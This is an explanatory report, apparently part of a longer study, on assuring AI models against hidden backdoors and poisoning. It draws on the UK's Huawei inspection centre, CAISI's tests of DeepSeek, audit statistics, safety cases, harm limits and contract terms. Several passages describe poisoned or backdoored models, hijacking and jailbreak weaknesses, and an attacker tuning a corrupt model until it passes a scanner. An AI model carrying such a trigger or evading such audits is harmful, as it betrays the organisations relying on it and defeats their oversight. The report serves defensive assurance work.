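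By mid-2018, after significant effort, Huawei and the centre had made one product that anyone could rebuild consistently. No British operator could use that version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* reports that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, that some of its tools gave varying results, and that components with the same version number contained different code. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

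By the end of 2019 the centre had matched only eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, and Huawei had done this as a special project without changing its normal process. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. The experts also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station, because Huawei did not supply the same one to all four UK operators. In 2020 Huawei met the NCSC's expectations for matching and promised to do the same for all official releases of the network products it sold in the UK. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering and security.

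These results are compatible because a match shows only that the experts have read the code that is running, not that the code is good.

### Poor engineering or sabotage

In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations with a staff of about 38 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. Some could have allowed an attacker with the right access to disable part of a network.

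The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference". It pointed out that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. This reading is sensible, since a state that wanted secret access to British networks would have little reason to leave hundreds of openings that its rivals could also use.

But the conclusion applies only to the defects that the experts found. Careless work also makes sabotage easier to hide, because a deliberate flaw can look just like the accidental ones around it. Good development records might help investigators tell them apart, and the NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each binary to the code and the people who wrote it. In 2019, however, the board had little confidence that Huawei could even establish what a given build contained.

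### The decision to remove the equipment

The limited assurance did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to restrict how much they used high-risk suppliers and to buy from them only under a risk-reduction plan that the NCSC had designed and overseen. Huawei had such a plan, and the centre was a large part of it.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, cutting it off from chips designed or made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around other chips or to rush to develop its own manufacturing tools. The centre would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools and products. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and might be impossible.

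In July the UK government announced that operators must remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the new technical advice was about whether Huawei could still function as a supplier and did not reflect any revised view of China's intentions.

The UK government made the removal of Huawei equipment a legal requirement in October 2022 (*Huawei legal notices issued*). Its *Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* also bars operators from using sanctions-affected equipment in any network except fixed fibre access. The government's reasons were broader than the NCSC's in 2020. Its *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* argues that Chinese law and state practice could force Huawei, or its employees without Huawei's knowledge, to put "covert and malicious functionality" into equipment.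 The notice does not allege that anyone had found such functionality. It also cites poor engineering, the sanctions and the danger of national dependency, since Huawei had an estimated 44% of the market for full-fibre networks and 35% for mobile access networks in 2019.

### What carries over to AI models

The technical work at Banbury has rough equivalents for AI, some easier and some much harder.

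| Task | For Huawei's equipment | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the reviewed version is the one in use | Compile the source code and compare binaries | Compare hashes of the weights, which is easier if the auditor has both files |
| Read what determines its behaviour | Review source code | Study weights that people cannot read, or search vast training data |
| Rebuild it from its ingredients | Compile the code again | Repeat the training, which can be extremely expensive |
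| Correct a fault | Rewrite the faulty code and test it | Retrain the model, without being sure that the fault has gone |

An auditor who has the generator model's weights avoids part of Huawei's problem, because the auditor can examine the same file that the power company runs. The auditor still has to check whether the declared data and code produced those weights. Reproducible training makes that check possible, but few developers offer it. As with Huawei's matched builds, reproducing the weights would not show that the data and code were harmless.

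The missing source code shows the risk of letting a supplier choose what inspectors see. A model vendor could likewise give auditors only part of its training data in a form that looked complete. Auditors would do better to copy the data from the vendor's working systems, or to check the data they are given against the logs of training jobs.

Continuing oversight also takes a lot of work. The NCSC wanted the Banbury centre to evaluate every relevant product at least every two years, and each additional version made that harder. A vendor that fine-tunes a separate generator model for each power company would create the same problem. Auditors could examine the shared base model once, but they would still have to check every fine-tuned version.

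The institutional arrangement may be the hardest part to copy. Huawei accepted government-directed inspectors because it wanted to sell to British operators. The developer of a free open-weight model may earn nothing from a power company, so it has much less reason to open its records. Even with Huawei's cooperation, a change in American trade law threatened the arrangement, and the inspection centre had to move into a separate company in November 2020 so that sanctions would not stop its work.

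### Government tests of AI models

The nearest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It has evaluated several Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government asked CAISI to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, used 19 benchmarks. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models did worse on nearly all the benchmarks and were far more vulnerable to hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets past a model's safety restrictions. The DeepSeek models also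 repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) presents the results as shortcomings in performance, cost, security and adoption.

A power company should take the hijacking results seriously, because an attacker can exploit that weakness without a backdoor. The test of political narratives is the closest to a search for hidden influence, but it would miss a bias that appears only with a trigger. In its published findings, CAISI does not report searching for triggers or scanning the weights for backdoors, even though DeepSeek's weights are public.

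The later evaluations focused more on capability. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On a public software engineering benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%.

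The private benchmark may be harder in ways that affect DeepSeek more, but the difference is a good reason to test models on material their developers have not seen. The difference is not evidence for or against a backdoor in either model.

A newer American scheme tests models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The order also let developers volunteer models for up to 30 days before broader release, but it did not require a licence or set any legal condition for release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) reported in August that the administration had finalised its plans and invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to discuss them. The administration had not published the metrics or said which results it would disclose.

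The assessment's benchmark measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A model could score high or low whether or not it has a backdoor. PYMNTS suggests that banks and other regulated companies could come to treat the assessment as a seal of inspection, which would be a mistake when checking for backdoors. Unless the government says that its testers also look for hidden behaviour, a power company should not treat participation as evidence about backdoors.

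Banerjee and Aarne propose more relevant exercises, in which teams from the intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security while private specialists tried to poison frontier models. The results would show whether a developer's defences could stop a realistic attack, although a developer that passed could still have missed an earlier one. They also want a centre where developers and security agencies share intelligence about threats, so that if one company were attacked, the others could be warned.

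### Excluding suppliers by origin

A power company that cannot verify a model can refuse models from certain suppliers or countries. This makes most sense when tests are weak. Suppose that 2% of models from one country and 0.5% from another contain a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 22% of these, as on the hardest AuditBench models, with no false alarms. A model from the first country that passes the audit still has about a 1.6% chance of containing a hidden objective. An unaudited model from the second country has a 0.5% chance, so choosing by country lowers the risk more than auditing does. If the audit detected 90%, a model from the first country that passed would have only about a 0.2% chance, and auditing would lower the risk more.

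Nobody knows the real percentages for any country, but a government can have good reasons to believe they differ between countries, as the British government did when it considered China's power over Huawei. Exclusion is also easy to apply when the origin is obvious, and it does not require the supplier's cooperation. After an attack, investigators can usually reach a domestic supplier's staff and records more easily than a foreign supplier's.

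The main objection is that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has been poisoned. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese operatives poison an American model. Its developer discovers the attack only after nine months, by which time banks and government agencies have deployed exploitable code that the model wrote. A ban on Chinese models would not have excluded this model. The attack that Pliny the Liberator demonstrated on DeepSeek R1 also came from outside the developer.

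A model's origin can also be hard to establish, as Cursor's customers found with Composer 2. Even knowing the base model may not be enough. CrowdStrike found R1's pattern of insecure code in a Llama model trained on R1's answers. A power company that wants to exclude Chinese influence would therefore need to know about the base model, the fine-tuning data and any model that generated that data. Exclusion is attractive when such provenance evidence is missing, but it requires much of the same evidence.

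A model's origin is still somewhat informative. CrowdStrike's findings about politically sensitive subjects and CAISI's about party narratives suggest that a developer's political environment can affect its models. This is a reason to test such models more thoroughly and to keep them out of the most sensitive uses. It is only weak evidence of a secret trigger, however, and the absence of a trigger cannot be inferred at all from a model being domestic.

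Some of Britain's reasons for removing Huawei apply less to a downloaded model. A power company that runs the model on its own computers does not need the developer to maintain it, and sanctions cannot change a file the company already has. A hosted model is more like Huawei's managed services, because the supplier can alter it or cut it off.

Excluding suppliers can also create risks. In July 2020 the NCSC considered recommending that British networks use no new Huawei equipment, but warned that this would seriously harm their security and resilience because there were so few other suppliers. Power companies could face a similar problem if exclusions left most of them relying on the same AI model. A backdoor in that model could then affect generators across the grid.

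## Deciding on use when verification is incomplete

The bank has to decide whether to use its fraud model even though no check can prove the model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible. After an audit, the bank can still estimate how likely the model is to be corrupt, and it can limit the harm a corrupt model could do.

### What a clean audit does to the odds

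Suppose that 1% of models like the bank's are corrupt, and that an audit flags 60% of the corrupt ones and 5% of the clean ones. These are the largely invented figures from the earlier market of 1,000 models, with half the false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are corrupt and 9,900 are clean. The audit passes 40 of the corrupt models and 9,405 of the clean ones, so the chance that a model is corrupt after passing is

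40 ÷ (40 + 9,405) ≈ 0.42%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A corrupt model has a 40% chance of passing and a clean one a 95% chance, so a pass multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, cutting them by more than half. The false alarm rate has little effect on this result. With no false alarms, the chance of corruption after a pass would still be 0.40%. Fewer false alarms would mainly make a flag more credible. In this example, a flagged model has about an 11% chance of being corrupt.

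If an audit flags corrupt and clean models equally often, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. Real audits can come close to this. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people examine records of experiments, some of which an expert had sabotaged. At their accuracy, if 1% of experiments were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the ones they flagged would be.

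### When a second audit helps

A second audit with the same error rates but independent errors would pass 16 of the remaining 40 corrupt models and about 8,935 of the clean ones. The chance that a model passing both audits is corrupt would fall to about 0.18%. But if both audits have the same blind spot, all 40 corrupt models would pass the second audit too.

Many pairs of audits fall somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how often an AI system and its auditor miss the same fault. It also works for two audits. If each misses a share p of corrupt models, then

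chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table assumes that their false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

| Correlation (ρ) | Corrupt models that pass both audits | Chance of corruption after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.42% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that, at a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones. The bank would therefore gain more from a different kind of evidence than from more of the same. Another scanner that looks for short, fixed triggers would probably miss the same backdoors as the first, but a review of the vendor's payment records might catch some of them.

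Engineers call a case that rests on separate lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares this to running two different versions of a program in the hope that they will not fail together. But Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly, and some backdoors may similarly be hard for any verification method to detect.

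### Numbers that an attacker can change

Nobody knows what share of models are corrupt. Past frequency is a reasonable guide to machine failures, but an attacker can study the defences before choosing a target. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that conventional risk estimates are therefore unjustified in general for terrorism. They add that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker uses it to decide where to attack. If banks audited vendors from one country thoroughly and approved the others with little scrutiny, a hostile state would have good reason to recruit an insider at one of the others.

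The detection rate is no more certain. Sheshadri and colleagues measured their rate on behaviours that researchers had planted, and an attacker may plant something else. An attacker with a copy of the bank's scanner could also keep adjusting a corrupt model until it passed. The detection rate against that attacker would be zero. Because the audit would reject only clean models, a pass would raise the chance that a model is corrupt from 1% to 1.05%.

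False alarm rates are easier to measure than detection rates. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) set advance targets of flagging at least 75% of backdoored updates and at most 9 of 320 clean ones. Meeting the second target would give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was below 5% for updates of that kind. No similar count can show how well a scanner would detect a backdoor that its testers have not thought of.

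The bank can instead try a range of values. This table keeps the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Chance of corruption before the audit | After a pass, if the audit detects 90% | If it detects 60% | If it detects 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.42% | 0.82% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The results differ by a factor of about 400, but the bank may not need to know which is right. Suppose the model would save the bank $2 million over the life of the contract, and a thief who knew a trigger could steal $50 million. On those figures alone, the model is worth using if the chance of that theft is below 4%, which is true of every entry in the table except the last. If the bank can limit the theft to $5 million, the threshold rises to 40%.

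At a 0.42% chance of corruption, a second independent audit would reduce the expected loss by about $120,000. Limiting the theft to $5 million would reduce it by about $190,000, and the limit would still work even if the audit's assumed detection rate were wrong. A hospital cannot simply compare expected losses this way, because the patients a corrupt sepsis tool would harm are not the people who save money by using it.

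### Reasonable assurance

Financial auditors also examine companies that may be trying to deceive them. They aim for "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one that matters to people who rely on the accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards used in many countries, calls this a high but not absolute level of assurance. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to recognise that methods that find errors may not find fraud. Fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because managers can often override the controls meant to prevent it.

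Collusion makes it harder still. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US public companies, and its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Several employees may give the same misleading explanation, or an outside company may send a false confirmation. In the bank's case, an engineer and a data supplier could agree on a false history for 250 payments, and an auditor who compared their accounts would find that they matched.

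Auditors cannot use these difficulties as an excuse. The IAASB tells them not to settle for less than persuasive evidence. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US markets regulator, criticises auditors who begin by stressing the limits of their responsibility. An auditor of an AI model can fairly write that no test rules out every backdoor, but only after asking for the payment records and access logs.

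Two features of the accounting standards would transfer well to AI. Auditors judge what is material by the circumstances as well as the amount. An AI auditor could do the same, since 250 poisoned payments in a million would be trivial by amount alone. Auditors also leave others to determine whether fraud legally occurred. An AI auditor could likewise report a backdoor and the evidence of who planted it, and leave a court to decide whether there was malice.

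### Safety cases

A safety case is the evidence and reasoning engineers present to show that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system.

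Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI developers have adopted safety cases. They think developers too often argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because test flights did not crash. A safety case can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision somebody has already made.

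For an unverified model, the most useful safety case is one that does not depend on the model being clean. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments of this type, in which safety comes from containment or from limits on what a system can do. The bank's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** a thief who knows a trigger cannot steal more than $5 million in a day.
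- **Argument:** the payment system stops automatic approvals to new recipients once they total $5 million that day, whatever scores the model gives.
- **Evidence:** staff replace the model with a program that approves everything, submit thousands of fake payments, and confirm that the limit holds.

The test in the last step imitates the worst possible backdoor without anyone needing to find the trigger. A hospital could do the same by switching off the sepsis tool's warnings in a simulation and checking whether staff still catch the cases.

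### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes a common scale for AI audits. Each level requires the access of the level below it, plus more. The costs are rough estimates for auditing a frontier developer.

| Level | Access | Time and cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, company statements and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
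| 2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, part of the training data, and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | All weights, training data, detailed logs, relevant staff and internal safety messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties, or compromised monitoring or hardware |
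| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither is likely to expose a company that sets out to deceive its auditors. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to do that, but neither was feasible in January 2026. The proposal suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Auditors therefore cannot yet fully meet a bank's request for an audit against malicious training.

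The bank's vendor is much smaller than a frontier developer, so auditors could probably examine all of its fine-tuning at lower cost. The audit would not cover the base model unless its developer took part. The prototype ratings in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) give a whole system the lowest rating if access is inadequate at any stage of its development. This is harsh on an honest vendor, but it prevents missing evidence from being counted as good evidence. The bank need not reject every model with the lowest rating, but it should limit what such a model can do.

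A level's name also gives little information about who did the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for independent assessments of AI developers without defining who is qualified to do them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict qualifications, but the accord does leave this undefined. Access to documents is not enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors given a million documents can do no more than auditors given none, because they primarily need access to people.

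### Limiting the harm

Engineers have long used precautions to limit the damage from parts they do not fully trust. Most of these work best against random or frequent faults, so they are less suited to a backdoor, which is deliberate and rarely triggered.

**Restricted authority** means limiting what the model can do by itself. The bank's daily limit would stop a thief from pushing through 5,000 payments of $10,000 in one afternoon, but not from taking $20,000 a week, or about $1 million a year. Restricting authority also does little for the sepsis tool or the generator model, which only issue warnings, because their backdoors would do harm by suppressing those warnings.

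An **independent safety function** protects against the same harm without relying on the model. The power company could fit each generator with a simple device that shuts it down when vibration passes a fixed level. The device would work no matter how rare the trigger was, as long as it had its own sensor and the model could not switch it off. It would prevent the generator from destroying itself, but an attacker who only wanted a power cut during a cold spell would still get one, so the company would also need spare capacity.

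With a second supplier, the bank could approve a payment only if both suppliers' models gave it a low score. If the other model normally catches nine frauds in ten, about 500 of the thief's 5,000 payments would get through instead of all of them. This protection could disappear if both vendors had fine-tuned the same corrupt base model, so the bank should ask about the base model before it signs the second contract. It should also run both models on every payment, because a model kept on standby for outages would not check the thief's payments.

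**Manual fallback** lets people take over when the bank, hospital or power company turns the model off. It helps only once somebody suspects a problem, and a rare failure may not raise suspicion. If someone finds a backdoor, though, manual fallback may be the only alternative to continuing with a model known to be corrupt. Nurses who have relied on a model's sepsis warnings for years may have lost the habit of looking for sepsis themselves, so the hospital would have to practise working without the model.

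**Staged introduction** is the weakest of these defences against a backdoor. The bank might use the model for 1% of payments in the first month and 10% in the second, which would expose common faults before they affected many payments. But a thief would wait to use the backdoor until the model handled every payment. The bank would do better to keep some payments permanently under its old system or human review, so that it can keep comparing the model's decisions with theirs.

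### Contract terms and liability

A contract can give the bank evidence and set who bears the loss, but it cannot remove a backdoor from the model. Vendors may offer a warranty that the model contains no backdoor "to the best of our knowledge", but to enforce it the bank would have to prove what the vendor knew. A warranty without those words covers a backdoor planted by an outsider, a rogue employee or the base model's developer, and the bank would only have to prove that the backdoor existed.

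The warranty is worth no more than the vendor can pay. If the contract limits liability to a year's fees of $500,000, the bank would bear almost all of the loss from a $50 million theft. An exception to the limit for fraud is less useful than it seems, because the bank would have to prove intent. The bank could instead ask for a higher limit that applies to any hidden behaviour, whatever its cause, and require the vendor to insure against that liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls on governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, so the bank should also check whether the vendor's policy excludes them.

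Audit rights should explicitly cover the weights, the fine-tuning data, the code, the access logs and time with the engineers, because a general right to "relevant information" invites an argument over each request. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that access agreements also specify how auditors may use and store what they see, and how to resolve disputes quickly. It adds that the audited company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, since it could then prepare for the next ones. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference.

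Records matter most if something goes wrong years later, so the contract should require the vendor to keep a copy of each released version, and the data, code and seeds that produced it, for as long as the bank uses the model and for some years afterwards. The vendor might go out of business or have a reason to alter the files, so the bank could have an independent company hold copies and record their hashes on the day of release.

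### Why an update reopens the question

An audit of the model's weights is evidence about one file. If the vendor changes that file, the audit no longer describes what the bank is using, even if the new version has the same name. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

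Without changing the weights, a vendor might alter the instructions that the model receives, the threshold for a low score, or the rule that decides which of several models handles a payment. Any of these changes could let fraudulent payments through without changing the hash of the weights. The bank's right to notice of updates should therefore cover them, and the bank should be allowed to stay on the old version while it checks the new one.

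The risk of corruption accumulates with each update. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of introducing corruption that the bank's checks miss. Over five years, 60 monthly updates would carry a combined chance of about 5.8%, far more than the 0.42% left after the first audit. Quarterly updates would reduce this to about 2%, if these larger updates were each no riskier than the monthly ones. The bank still has to update the model, because thieves change their methods and an old fraud model gets steadily worse at catching them.

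Some auditors have begun to plan for this. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that includes quarterly retests of AI agents. If the vendor updated its model every month, two or three new versions could go into use between tests, so the bank would do better to retest at each update than every quarter.
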